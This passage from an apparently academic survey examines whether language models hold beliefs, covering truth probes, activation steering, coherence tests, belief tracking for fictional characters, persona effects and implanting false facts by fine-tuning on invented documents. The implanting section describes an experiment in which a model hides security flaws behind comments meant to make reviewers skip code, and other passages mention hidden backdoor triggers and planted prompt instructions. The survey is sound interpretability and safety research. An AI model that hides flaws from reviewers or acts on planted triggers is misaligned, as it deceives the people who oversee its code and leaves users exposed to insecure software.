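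*The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a test of honesty, attributes a belief to a model when its answers to several related questions agree, rather than relying on a single answer or a probe. It finds that larger models pass this check more often. This approach suits dispositionalists, who see one answer as only a small part of the pattern that makes up a belief. By their standard, a model that recognises an author's name but never produces it in 1,000 attempts has at most part of the belief that she wrote the book. A representationalist could say that the state the probe detects is the belief and that the model's answer fails to express it, but only if the model itself uses that state. The probe's accuracy doesn't show that it does, since the niece's forecasts are accurate too. To find out, researchers have to change the state and see whether the model's answers change accordingly.

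## Whether truth directions guide answers and fit together

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) changed the activations that a truth probe reads in Meta's LLaMA-2 models. To find out where to intervene, they gave a model two labelled examples followed by "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:", which it should complete with "FALSE". They ran it again with Toronto in place of Chicago and copied activations from that run into the first, one layer and position at a time. Three groups of copied activations pushed the answer towards "TRUE". They were at the city's name, at the end of the statement (its last word and the full stop), and at the final position, where the model is about to answer. The group at the end of the statement seemed to hold a summary of whether the statement was true.

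### Making false statements pass as true

Next they needed a direction to push along. A trained linear probe may not supply the best one, because training tilts its weights away from any other feature that overlaps with truth. Marks and Tegmark therefore also tried subtracting the average activation of false statements from the average activation of true ones:

$$\theta = \mu_{\text{true}} - \mu_{\text{false}}$$

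They computed $\theta$ from statements about cities and added it while the model judged false statements about Spanish words, such as "The Spanish word 'fruta' means 'goat'". Let $D$ be the average probability of "TRUE" minus that of "FALSE", and $D^*$ the same quantity after the intervention. The size of the effect is

$$\frac{D^*_{\text{false}} - D_{\text{false}}}{D_{\text{true}} - D_{\text{false}}}$$

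If $D$ were −0.8 for false statements and 0.8 for true ones, and the intervention raised the first figure to 0.56, the effect would be 1.36/1.6 = 0.85. An effect of 1 means that the model labels false statements "TRUE" as confidently as it labels true ones. The researchers also subtracted the direction from true statements. These are the results for the 13-billion-parameter model:

| Source of the direction | Method | False made true | True made false |
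|---|---|---|---|
| Cities, plain and negated | Difference of averages | 0.85 | 0.97 |
| Cities, plain and negated | Trained linear probe | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| Cities, plain and negated | CCS | 0.31 | 0.73 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Difference of averages | 0.70 | 0.54 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Trained linear probe | 0.05 | 0.08 |

Bayat Makou, Böge and colleagues (2026), in *MURANO*, repeated the strongest intervention and got 0.88 and 0.98.

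These effects show that later layers respond to the direction, even on a subject that was not used to find it. Probe accuracy could not have shown this. The three methods trained on cities classified the Spanish statements about equally well, but their directions had very different effects.

The direction in the fourth row may change the model's answers without representing truth. It comes from text that states no facts and ends in either the most likely next token or the hundredth most likely. It separates true statements from false ones poorly, and on some datasets it does worse than guessing. Pushing the model along it still produced most of the difference between "FALSE" and "TRUE". One probable reason is that truth and likelihood nearly coincide among the Spanish statements, with a correlation of 0.95, though Marks and Tegmark leave the question open. Negated Spanish statements would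 make a better test, because their correlation is −0.89, so pushing towards "likely" should often push away from "true".

### Paths the network does not normally use

Steering can also work by setting off a computation that the network never runs on its own. Suppose an activation consists of two numbers. The first is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, but no later layer reads it. The second is 0 for every statement, but later layers would answer "TRUE" if it rose. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) calls the first direction disconnected and the second dormant. Now take a false statement, (−1, 0), and replace its component along the diagonal (1, 1) with that of a true statement, (1, 0). The result is

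$$(-1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1)$$

The answer flips to "TRUE", although the number that causes this never varies in normal use. Copying the whole activation from the true statement would have given (1, 0) and left the answer unchanged, so comparing the two patches can expose the illusion. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) cites a real case. A model had to finish a sentence in which Mary and John visit a shop and John hands someone a drink, so the right next word is "Mary". Patching one direction cut the model's preference for the right name by 46.7 percent, but patching the entire layer output that contained it did not reduce the preference.

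Marks and Tegmark's result is fairly safe from this objection. Copying whole activations at the end of the statement changed the model's answer. A difference of averages also contains no dormant part, because a dormant part is the same for true and false statements and cancels out when one average is subtracted from the other.

The size of Marks and Tegmark's intervention is more of a problem. In their replication, Bayat Makou and colleagues add the vector at two positions in every layer from 8 to 14. Each layer adds to a running total, so seven additions could move the activation well past where any true statement would put it. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) found that common interventions, including shifts along a difference of averages, often produce activations unlike those from any normal input.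 Sometimes this is harmless because the unnatural part doesn't affect later layers, but sometimes it activates a hidden pathway that seems to confirm the researcher's hypothesis. Marks and Tegmark's results therefore show that LLaMA-2 can take its answer from this direction, and make it likely, but not certain, that it normally does.

Intervening on other decodable states has not reliably changed what the model does. Shai and colleagues had decoded an ideal observer's probabilities from small transformers without intervening on them. *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) reports that a probe also recovers such probabilities from a language model, OLMo-2-1B, but that interventions failed even when they replaced the full activation. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes a direction that separated true from false perfectly, yet adding more of it did not steadily change how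 often the model told the truth to a rival. The amounts added were small, at most 8.6 percent of an activation's typical size, which weakens that result.

### Taking back an answer

A belief should affect more than whether a model labels statements "TRUE" or "FALSE". Yang and Jia (2025), in *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, studied whether models take back their own errors. For example, a model may name Hillary Clinton as a politician born in New York City, even though it answers correctly when asked separately where she was born. The researchers collected such errors from three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and let each model continue writing. The models took back at most about a quarter of the errors, and often far fewer.

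A probe trained on unrelated trivia questions predicted these retractions better than it predicted whether the answer was correct. Yang and Jia then steered the models along a direction derived from the same trivia, only at the last token of the answer. Steering towards "incorrect" made the models retract more than 70 percent of their answers, right and wrong alike, and steering towards "correct" brought retractions close to zero. Without steering, Llama 3.1-8B stopped right after its answer 74 percent of the time on questions like the one about politicians. When steered towards "incorrect", it almost never stopped there and tended to add details such as the person's birthplace, which gave it a chance to detect the mistake.

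This is better evidence that the state plays the role of a belief than a changed label would be, because doubting what one has just said is a normal reason to check it. However, the researchers chose the layers and strengths by searching for settings that worked, so the size of the effect is weak evidence of how strongly the state acts by itself.

### From premises to conclusions

Beliefs also combine to produce other beliefs. In *Truth-value judgment in language models*, Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) tested whether truth directions reflect this by giving models a hypothesis either alone or after premises. One hypothesis was that New York's shortest days come in December, with the premises that New York is in the northern hemisphere and that December is winter there.

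A linear probe trained on hypotheses without premises and applied to LLaMA-2-7b gave an average reading of 0.50 for hypotheses on their own, 0.78 after supporting premises and 0.24 after contradicting ones. When the text called the supporting premises incorrect, the reading fell to 0.59. That is between the 0.50 or below expected from a model that treated the text as true and the 0.78 expected from one that relied on its own knowledge of geography. In its later layers, an instruction-tuned version of OLMo-7B tended more towards treating the text as true than the version without that training. Treating a premise as true for the length of a prompt is closer to accepting it than to believing it.

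An unrelated premise moved the probe's reading about 90 percent as far as a relevant one did, and a string of random characters moved it just as far. Training the probe on hypotheses with premises reduced both figures to between 50 and 60 percent. The probe was therefore partly responsible for the effect, but a credence about daylight in New York should not respond to random characters at all.

Schouten and colleagues also intervened on the premises, using Marks and Tegmark's method on LLaMA-2-13b. They shifted the model's internal state for a premise towards "false" along a truth direction, then read the hypothesis along the same direction. Hypotheses that followed from the premise became less probable and those that contradicted it became more probable, as expected if the model uses this state in inference. The largest change was only about ten percentage points. The model can also reach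 a conclusion by attending to the premise's words, which the intervention doesn't change, so the truth direction is probably one of several ways it reaches conclusions.

### A test of all four criteria

Each of these experiments covers part of what Herrmann and Levinstein ask for. Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, tested language models against all four criteria: accuracy, use, coherence and uniformity. They trained linear probes, with controls, on the residual stream and on the outputs of individual attention heads, many of which work in parallel in each layer.

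Probes separated true from false statements strongly in large models, which met the standard of accuracy well. Steering along the probes' directions reliably changed the models' later behavior, which is evidence of use. Probes trained on diverse data found directions that stayed consistent across subjects, which supports uniformity. Coherence, measured with calibrated probes and by applying probes across datasets, was only moderate. The results were most encouraging for single attention heads.

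The uniformity result depends on training probes on diverse data. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) found that probes trained on one kind of truth, such as definitions or facts about fictional worlds, transferred well to other kinds, but performed near chance on cases where Llama-3.3-70B changed its answer to please a user. A probe trained on all of these cases together worked on all of them. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) found that the direction also depends on the layer and on whether the prompt asks the model to judge correctness. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) reports consistent directions only in more capable models.

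A direction that meets the uniformity criterion may still fail the use criterion. Herrmann and Levinstein expect that moving a model from false beliefs to true ones will generally improve its performance. Ying and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-8B on 1,024 factual questions and measured the ratio of the probability of a correct answer to that of an incorrect one. Steering along domain-specific directions raised this ratio by about 5 percent on average, while steering along the general direction lowered it by about 7 percent. They suggest that the general direction may be a mixture of the specific ones, and that the model uses only the specific ones.

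However, their method does not fairly test the general direction. They added the same push for both answers, and marking both "true" does not help the model choose between them. Mendozza and Søgaard's steering result is more favourable, but calling a state a belief requires a single state that meets all the criteria, rather than a different direction for each.

Single attention heads are attractive to study because each is a definite part of the network whose output researchers can trace, whereas a direction in the residual stream may blend the work of many components. But a model with 32 layers of 32 heads has 1,024 of them, and the best will look good partly by luck unless the researcher picks it on one set of data and tests it on another. A single head may also not capture what the model believes. If many heads each carry some evidence about whether a sentence is true, the model's credence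 would depend on how later layers combine that evidence.

Mendozza and Søgaard argue that their results fit some standard philosophical accounts of belief, such as minimal functionalism. On a natural reading of that view, a state needs to play only the core role of a belief, which is to vary with the facts, affect behaviour and fit reasonably well with other such states. The results support belief in this sense, but they give less support for belief under a full functionalism like David Lewis's, which also requires desires for the beliefs to work with.

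A shorter list of functions fits more states, and this one could also fit acceptance, which Friedman and Duede distinguish from belief. So meeting a minimal list is good reason to say that a model has some attitude to a proposition, but not that the attitude is belief. Mendozza and Søgaard appropriately draw the broader conclusion that language models can maintain "propositional attitudes" under such accounts.

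### What coherence demands

Suppose a probe gives these credences:

| Statement | Credence |
|---|---|
| $A$: Surat is in India | 0.90 |
| not $A$ | 0.20 |
| $B$: Oslo is in Norway | 0.80 |
| $A$ and $B$ | 0.85 |

The first two add up to 1.1 instead of 1. Someone who bet on these credences would pay 90 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if Surat is in India, and 20 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it isn't. Exactly one ticket wins, so they lose 10 cents wherever Surat is. The last figure is too high, because "$A$ and $B$" can't be more probable than $B$. There is also a lower limit. If $A$ has a 0.1 chance of being false and $B$ a 0.2 chance, the chance that at least one is false is at most 0.3, so the credence in "$A$ and $B$" must be between 0.7 and 0.8.

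The credences for $A$ and its negation are each 0.05 away from the nearest coherent values, which are 0.85 and 0.15.

In *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026) measured this kind of distance in 12 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. Their probe divided probability among "true", "false" and "neither", and they applied it to single statements and to conditionals of the form "Given $x$, $P$". In the logic they use, such a conditional is true only if $P$ is, so it can't be more probable than $P$. Coherence requires this and three similar inequalities. At most 0.21 percent of the pairs of $x$ and $P$ satisfied all four in any model on any subject.

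The violations were mostly small. The typical change needed to restore coherence was 0.015 for the locations of cities, 0.052 for the medical uses of drugs and 0.062 for definitions of words. Measurement noise alone makes exact coherence unlikely. The researchers also measured statements and conditionals separately, so some of the mismatch may come from the probes.

Their main interest was in how well a belief holds up next to the model's other commitments. They define the stability of a belief $P$ as

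$$\gamma(P) = \frac{\text{number of } x \text{ for which } \Pr(P \mid x) > t}{\text{number of all } x}$$

where $x$ ranges over the other statements that the model doesn't disbelieve, and $t$ is the lowest probability at which the probe counts something as believed. If a belief stays above $t$ given 176 out of 200 such statements, its stability is 0.88. That was the typical average for cities, compared with 0.71 for drugs and 0.74 for definitions.

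Dies and colleagues then paired beliefs that had similar probabilities but different stability, and challenged the models three times on each belief. The models' confidence changed more on the less stable beliefs in 30 of 36 combinations of model and subject, but the differences were small. The evidence clearly favoured this pattern in 11 combinations and the opposite in one. In the other 24, the data were consistent with no difference. These results modestly support the idea that the probe readings form a system that is related to behaviour.

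Matta, Naphade and Zou report worse results in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*. Using common methods of estimating a model's confidence, they found lower confidence on the logically easier question 31 percent of the time, and improving calibration did not help. This is compatible with the earlier finding because the 31 percent includes violations of any size. *Assessing the Belief Consistency of Large Language Models* (2026) finds that scale alone does not make models more consistent, though further training on code and mathematics helps.

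### How much incoherence a believer can have

People's beliefs can be incoherent too. In 1983 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described an experiment about Linda, an imaginary philosophy graduate with a history of political activism. Most participants thought she was more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which can't be right because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. They still had beliefs about Linda, so no sensible account of belief can require exact coherence.

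Representationalists can tolerate the most incoherence. If each belief is a separate internal state with its own causal role, two contradictory beliefs can coexist as long as each plays its role. For representationalists, if intervening on a state doesn't change the model's answers, that counts against the state being a belief far more than a credence of 0.85 where coherence allows at most 0.8.

Functionalists can accept some incoherence in beliefs, because the commonplaces that define belief describe people, who reason imperfectly. But they do require evidence and inference to have roughly their usual effects. A departure from coherence of a few hundredths therefore hardly matters to them. If better probes continue to show that random characters can move a probe's reading as far as a relevant premise does, that matters much more.

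Dispositionalists treat whether a model believes something as a matter of degree. If a model names Hillary Clinton as someone born in New York, stands by that answer, and then gives another birthplace when asked where she was born, it has some of the dispositions of each belief. Schwitzgebel thinks we should describe that mixture rather than insist on a yes or no.

Interpretationists have the least room for inconsistency, since they attribute the set of beliefs that makes the most sense of everything a system does. Random errors matter little, because one credence can still fit the answers well on average. Smolin and Wilder ask only that a single number reconstruct a model's answers "with reasonable fidelity". Systematic errors are a bigger problem, because no single credence would fit a model that reliably showed one credence in one context and a very different one in another. Lewis described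 a similar conflict in his own beliefs. He had once believed that a street in Princeton ran east to west, that the nearby railway ran north to south, and that the two were parallel. He concluded that his beliefs had been divided into fragments, each consistent and each guiding him on different occasions. An interpretationist could say the same of a language model, but would then have to find out which fragment is active before using a probe's reading to predict an answer.

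## Decoding the beliefs of characters and speakers

Much of the text a language model reads is about what people think, and a model can keep track of those beliefs without sharing them. Psychologists test this ability in children with a false-belief story. Maxi leaves his chocolate in the blue cupboard, someone moves it to the green one while he is out, and the child has to say where Maxi will look. A child who understands why Maxi will go to the blue cupboard represents the proposition that the chocolate is there, but doesn't believe it. If a language model does the same, a probe could decode a belief the model does not hold.

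### What Noor thinks is in the pitcher

Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) tested this with short stories. In one, a barista named Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, a coworker swaps it for almond milk, and Noor either sees the swap or misses it. They followed the story with a statement about what the pitcher contains and recorded the output of every attention head in Mistral-7B at the last token. They trained one set of linear probes to predict whether the statement was true in the story, which they called the "oracle" view, and another to predict whether Noor would believe it. The two views differ only when Noor misses the swap.

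Many heads predicted the oracle view accurately. Most predicted the character's view no better than chance, but a group in the middle layers exceeded 80 percent accuracy.

The researchers then steered the most informative heads while the model answered questions about what characters believe. Steering towards "the character believes this" had almost no effect. Steering along a direction for statements that the character accepts and the oracle rejects worked much better. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, and the last column counts stories that the model got right in both versions.

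| Model | Character misses the change | Character sees the change | Both versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 33 | 95 | 31 |
| Mistral-7B, steered | 66 | 85 | 58 |
| DeepSeek-7B | 47 | 73 | 37 |
| DeepSeek-7B, steered | 74 | 63 | 38 |

The last column is the most informative, because steering that simply favoured the pitcher's old contents would raise the first column and lower the second. The last column's value nearly doubled for Mistral, which suggests that these heads help the model track what characters believe. It barely changed for DeepSeek, so steering did little to help that model tell the two versions apart.

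Zhu and colleagues interpret the oracle view as the model's own belief. But Noor and the pitcher are fictional, so there is no real pitcher for the model to have a belief about. A reader who says "almond milk" is reporting what is true in the story. Both probes can therefore succeed without decoding anything the model believes about the world.

Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025), in *Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations*, added control tasks and concluded that spurious correlations do not explain the representations of other people's beliefs. These representations improved with model size and fine-tuning, but were fragile when the prompt changed. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the oracle view was fairly stable, while the character's view shifted even with prompt changes that should make no difference. Targeted edits to the activations could correct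 wrong answers, so fragile representations can still affect what the model says.

### How a model looks up a character's belief

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, traced how Llama-3-70B-Instruct produces such answers. In their stories, two people each fill a container. Suppose Bob fills a bottle with beer, Carla then fills a cup with coffee, and neither sees what the other does. The model is then asked what Carla believes the cup contains.

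While reading the story, the model marks each character, container and drink as the first or second of its kind. It stores the marks for Carla and the cup at the word "coffee", along with the mark for coffee itself. When the question comes, it copies the marks for Carla and the cup to the last token. Attention then compares the copied marks with those stored at each drink.

A toy version shows how the comparison works. Write "first" as (1, 0) and "second" as (0, 1), and put the character's mark before the container's. Beer then has the label (1, 0, 1, 0), while coffee has (0, 1, 0, 1), and so does the question about Carla and the cup. Multiplying matching entries and adding them up gives

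$$\text{coffee: } (0,1,0,1)\cdot(0,1,0,1) = 2, \qquad \text{beer: } (0,1,0,1)\cdot(1,0,1,0) = 0$$

The model therefore attends to "coffee", but at first it retrieves only the mark "second drink". It then uses that mark to find the drink and copies the word "coffee". Prakash and colleagues call these steps the binding lookback and the answer lookback. A question about Bob and the cup would match each drink on only one mark, and the correct answer would be "unknown".

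In a second story, Carla and the cup come first and the cup contains tea. If this account is right, the last token of that story should hold the mark "first drink" before it holds the word "tea". Copying that token's activation into the run on the original story should then make the model answer "beer", which is wrong for both stories. The model answered "beer" almost every time when researchers copied activations from layers 34 to 52. When they copied them from layer 56 onwards, it answered "tea".

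When the text adds that Bob can observe Carla, a third lookback brings in information about her, and the model can then answer "coffee" for Bob too. Prakash and colleagues could not establish exactly what this lookback retrieves. They analysed only the stories that the model answered correctly, which were at least 95 percent of the total.

Nothing in the first two lookbacks is specific to belief. The same steps could answer the question of what Carla poured into the cup.

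### One slot for belief and reality

Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, looked for where a model distinguishes what a character believes from what is true. Their models read texts such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." and then had to complete a sentence about what Anna thinks or about the facts.

The researchers searched for a small set of directions that controlled the colour in the answer. When they swapped the part of the activation along those directions between two runs, the answer changed to the other run's colour. Directions found using questions about belief also controlled answers about reality, with 87 to 95 percent of their normal effect in models from three families. This "value slot" therefore holds a colour without marking it as believed or real. It works the same way whether the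 text states Anna's belief or the model must infer it from what she saw.

The model chooses between the two colours at the end of the question. Steele and colleagues took a small part of the activation from a text about someone's belief about a different object, of a different colour, and inserted it at the last token of "The cup is". The model's answer changed from "red" to "blue", the colour Anna believes the cup to be, and was never the colour from the other text. The inserted part had therefore changed which colour the model looked up. A separate set of directions selects the cup's real colour.

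The researchers also removed these directions during ordinary runs, to check that they had not merely activated a path the model doesn't normally use. In OLMo-2-7B, removing the belief directions cut correct answers about belief from 96 percent to zero, while removing random directions had almost no effect.

A probe alone would have suggested a different location. In one of the models, a linear probe at the colour word perfectly distinguished believed colours from real ones, which is unsurprising because the words "Anna believes" come just before the colour. But the part of the activation that controls the answer does not distinguish between them.

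For a functionalist, this illustrates how a model can process a content separately from the attitude toward it. The slot supplies "the cup is blue", and a later step determines whether it serves as Anna's belief or as a fact. Someone who decoded only the slot would miss the attitude. However, the attitude is Anna's, and "reality" is whatever the text describes, so the model may believe neither sentence. Steele and colleagues take no position on whether any of these states is a belief. They used a small set of sentence templates and models with only 7 or 14 billion parameters.

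### Does a model believe what it reads?

When a model reads "Greg is a nurse. Laura is a physicist", a list of its active concepts does not show who has which job. *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes* (Feng, Russell and Steinhardt, 2025) decodes whole propositions, such as WorksAs(Greg, nurse). Its probes identify names and jobs at individual tokens, then match them by comparing the tokens along a few directions in which "Greg" resembles "nurse" but not "physicist". The researchers trained the probes on simple English templates, but the probes also worked on short stories and Spanish translations.

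The decoded propositions stayed true to the text in three settings where the model's answers did not: when the prompt contained planted instructions, when training had given the model a hidden trigger for bad behaviour, and when gender bias distorted its answers. Feng and colleagues suggest that models often misreport a text they have represented faithfully.

Such a representation is arguably a belief. If a model working as an office assistant reads in the staff directory that Greg is a nurse, the resulting representation depends on evidence about Greg and may well guide what the model does next.

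But "faithful" here means faithful to the text, which could be a novel or a lie. To test for belief, researchers could put the same sentence in a directory, a novel and the testimony of a known liar, and after each one ask the model whom to call when someone in the office collapses. If the probe gives the same reading each time but the model names Greg only after reading the directory, the probe has decoded what the text claims, and something else determines whether the model believes it.

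### When the model plays the speaker

In a conversation, the model writes one speaker's lines, which makes it harder to separate that speaker's beliefs from its own. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) used yes-or-no questions to train a truth probe on Gemma 3 27B. They included prompts telling the model to answer wrongly because it was "opposite day", so that the probe would not simply learn which answer the model was likely to give.

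They then fed the model prewritten conversations as though it had taken part in them. In one, its character praises the spiritual power of chakras and eventually claims to be a god. The probe's readings for basic science stayed roughly the same, but its readings for questions about chakras reversed, so false answers now looked true. When two copies of a model argued about whether they were conscious, the readings flipped whenever the speaker changed. They changed much less when the conversation showed the model writing a science fiction story.

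Lampinen and colleagues attribute these reversals to role-play rather than to changes in what the model believes. That seems right for the argument between the two copies, since a belief should not reverse whenever the other side speaks. The probe may detect what the current speaker would call true. Training it on opposite day rules out only one version of this possibility. The researchers also did not show that the decoded states cause the model's answers.

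Other kinds of role-play have much less effect. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) had models play historical figures and compared false statements the figure would have believed with false statements the figure would have rejected. Beckmann and Butlin (2026) write in *Where is the Mind?* that even convincing performances left the models' representations of truth largely intact. Changes were broader in emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow bad task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model malicious in general.

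### Model, conversation or persona

If a decoded state is a belief, something must hold it. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers argues that we talk to a virtual entity tied to the conversation's thread of memory, which continues even if another model takes over halfway. He rejects the view that we talk to the trained model, because its weights do not change during a conversation and the same weights produce very different behaviour in different contexts. He also rejects the hardware, because one conversation may move between servers in different cities. He attributes "quasi-beliefs" to the virtual entity, which leaves open whether they are real beliefs.

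Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman, in *What Does ChatGPT Want?* (2025), take an interpretationist approach and look for something whose actions can be predicted well from a single set of beliefs and desires. A model's behaviour across all its conversations is too varied to predict this way, so they choose the instance, meaning the model as it runs in one conversation. They expect an instance to want to be helpful, honest and harmless, and to pursue any goals the prompt adds.

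Beckmann and Butlin also favour the instance over Chalmers's thread. As a model processes a conversation, it stores activations that later attention steps use, and these contain more information than the transcript. For example, when Claude had to rhyme with "grab it", a feature for "rabbit" became active before Claude began the next line. A second model taking over mid-line would receive the words but not this plan, and might end the line with "habit" instead. Beckmann and Butlin conclude that a conversation passed from one model to another in this way contains two minds, one after the other.

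Beckmann and Butlin then propose two further candidates based on personas, which are stable characters that a model can return to. One persona is the usual helpful assistant. Another is "Aura", Chalmers's name for a character some users meet in long conversations that claims to be conscious. On the instance-persona view, a change from the assistant to Aura replaces one mind with another. On the model-persona view, Aura is a single mind that exists wherever the model's mechanisms for that persona are active. They leave open which of the three views is right.

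A small experiment used a conversation in which Qwen 3 32B had taken on the persona Aura, and edited only the stored activations from the model's own earlier turns, shifting them towards the assistant persona. When asked ten times who it was, the model called itself a "ghost in the machine" every time without the edit and a "language model" every time with it. The persona therefore persists partly through stored activations, which fits either view that ties a mind to one conversation.

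Probes could help decide between these candidates, but readings that stay the same everywhere, like Gemma's on basic science, would not. Such readings fit the idea that the model is the believer, but they also fit the idea that a conversation or persona is, because every conversation and persona inherits what the weights store.

A probe's reading would be evidence that a belief belongs to the instance if the reading changed with what the model learned in a conversation and survived a change of persona. Suppose a user mentions that their train leaves at six, and the model later adopts a persona called Aura. If a probe still decodes "six" and Aura plans around it, the belief seems to belong to the whole conversation. Beckmann and Butlin count such shared memories as a problem for the instance-persona view, because the new mind would start with another mind's memories.

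Smolin and Wilder found related evidence in models' behaviour. They had two models reason about the same case several times, and asked for several probabilities after each line of reasoning. About half the variation in the answers depended on which line of reasoning came before. But answers given after one line of reasoning helped to predict decisions made after another, so instances of the same model have much in common.

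If a reading reversed when the persona changed but the evidence did not, that would favour the persona views. Beckmann and Butlin cite Lampinen and colleagues' results as an example, although Lampinen and colleagues interpret them as only role-play. Researchers could settle this by checking whether the reversed state also guides choices and inferences on matters the conversation never touched, as a belief would but an actor's lines normally would not.

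The model-persona view also predicts that Aura's characteristic beliefs will reappear whenever the persona does, so a probe trained on Aura in one conversation should work in others. But Aura doesn't carry what it learns in one conversation into the next. If two users gave it contradictory news, then on this view one mind would believe both reports. Beckmann and Butlin compare this to a person who believes different things at different times, but a person can usually remember the earlier belief and revise it.

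## Facts implanted by training on invented documents

Researchers rarely know in advance what a model believes, and the labels used to train a truth probe show only which claims are true. Researchers can address this by training a model to believe something false, such as that cakes bake at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. They then know which claim they added and can compare the model with its earlier version. A probe that detects the model's current beliefs should now classify the 450°F claim as true, while a probe that detects what the model originally learned should not. Researchers can then check whether the model's answers and inferences have changed along with the probe's output.

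### Writing the evidence for a false claim

*Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning* (Wang, Griffin and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual method, which is to fine-tune, or further train, an existing model on a large set of invented documents. The researchers begin with a detailed description of a world in which the claim is true, and condense it into a few key facts. For each fact, a language model lists kinds of document that might mention it, such as news articles and textbook chapters. It then plans specific documents of each kind, writes them, and revises each one to remove inconsistencies. The researchers then train the target model to predict these documents, typically 40,000 of them, token by token, as it originally learned from web pages.

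They count a model as believing a fact if it is "behaving consistently with that fact in a wide range of contexts", which is close to Schwitzgebel's belief*. By this standard, some of their implants only partly worked. After training on documents in which gravity weakens with the cube of distance rather than the square, Claude 3.5 Haiku used the cubic law to solve a physics problem. But when given descriptions of both laws and asked to reason about which was more likely, it chose the correct one.

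In another experiment, researchers implanted in a model the claim that human reviewers always skip code that follows a comment like "ignore the below code", then instructed it to hide security flaws in its code. The model sometimes added such comments, but it nearly always rejected the claim when asked to compare it with the truth. Its attitude to the claim therefore looks more like acceptance, in the sense of acting as if the claim were true, than belief.

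*How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief in your LLM?* replicates some of this work and argues that the main problem is measuring belief, because models have a collection of belief-like tendencies rather than well-defined beliefs.

### Measuring how deep a belief goes

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) measured how closely an implanted claim behaves like something the model learned in its original training. They implanted 24 false claims, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B and ran three kinds of test.

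One kind of test checks whether the model uses the claim in related tasks. For the cake claim, the researchers asked for smart-oven code, safety rules for a commercial bakery, and an estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how fast hot ovens wear out. A second kind checks whether the model still treats the claim as true when challenged. The researchers told the model that its recent training had contained a falsehood and to reason from first principles, asked it to find the errors in a text that stated the claim, or had a second model argue against the claim for four turns. The last kind uses probes to check whether the model represents the claim the same way it represents genuine knowledge.

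They compared training on invented documents with two alternatives, prompting and AlphaEdit. For prompting, they wrote 20 persuasive prompts for each claim and kept the best. AlphaEdit alters the weights that link two concepts, such as cake baking and 350°F.

AlphaEdit did poorly throughout, often implanting one aspect of a claim without the rest. Prompted models used the claim in related tasks, but often abandoned it when another model challenged it. Models trained on documents mostly kept the claim, and often argued that the other model was wrong. Longer reasoning did not consistently weaken the implanted claims in Qwen3-32B, which reversed its position partway through its reasoning at most 10 percent of the time. Models trained only on English documents also gave the implanted answers in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean.

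*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) tested training a model on documents so that it would adopt whatever facts appeared in a marked part of its prompt. This worked better than prompting alone, but the model still abandoned the claims after several turns of argument.

Standard truth probes classified most implanted claims as true and the facts those claims replaced as false, whether the claims were implanted by prompting or by training on documents. A probe can therefore classify a claim as true even when the model gives it up after a short argument, so this kind of probe cannot tell belief from acceptance.

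### Plausible and implausible claims

Slocum and colleagues therefore built a stricter probe. They implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and also included 20 facts they had not implanted in the probe's data. They trained a linear probe to separate true from false on 59 of the 60 topics, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for every topic. They implanted true claims as well as false ones so that the probe could not succeed just by detecting that a claim came from invented documents.

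| Kind of false claim | Example | Did the stricter probe detect it? |
|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Never |
| Event before the data ends | Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | In 2 of 5 cases |
| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | Yes |
| Blatant error | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Yes |

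The behavioural tests gave a similar ranking, and the blatant errors were the most fragile. The model trained on cubic gravity used it to solve physics problems, as Haiku had, but called it false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

Implanting worked best for false facts about events after the model's training data ended, since the model had no record of those events and so had the least to unlearn. The researchers had also chosen surprising real events, so the false versions, in which those events never happened, often seemed more plausible to the model from the start. These results show that training can add a belief that passes for knowledge, but they are weaker evidence about whether it can replace an existing one.

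If the stricter probe detects a claim, that doesn't prove the model disbelieves it either. The researchers who analysed one such probe found that it relied partly on a "normalness" feature, which responds to conventional, unsurprising text. The invented documents used words of surprise far more often than ordinary web pages do, so the probe may have been detecting the documents' tone.

### Grafting a belief onto a finished model

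Developers first train a language model to predict text, which produces a base model, and then train it further to be an assistant. Researchers usually implant claims in the finished assistant, which can damage other things it has learned. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, train the base model on the documents instead, and add the resulting change in its weights to the assistant:

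$$\theta_{\text{graft}} = \theta_{\text{assistant}} + (\theta_{\text{base, after documents}} - \theta_{\text{base}})$$

If training on the documents changes one of the base model's weights from 0.50 to 0.53, and the same weight is 0.62 in the assistant, the grafted weight is 0.62 + 0.03 = 0.65.

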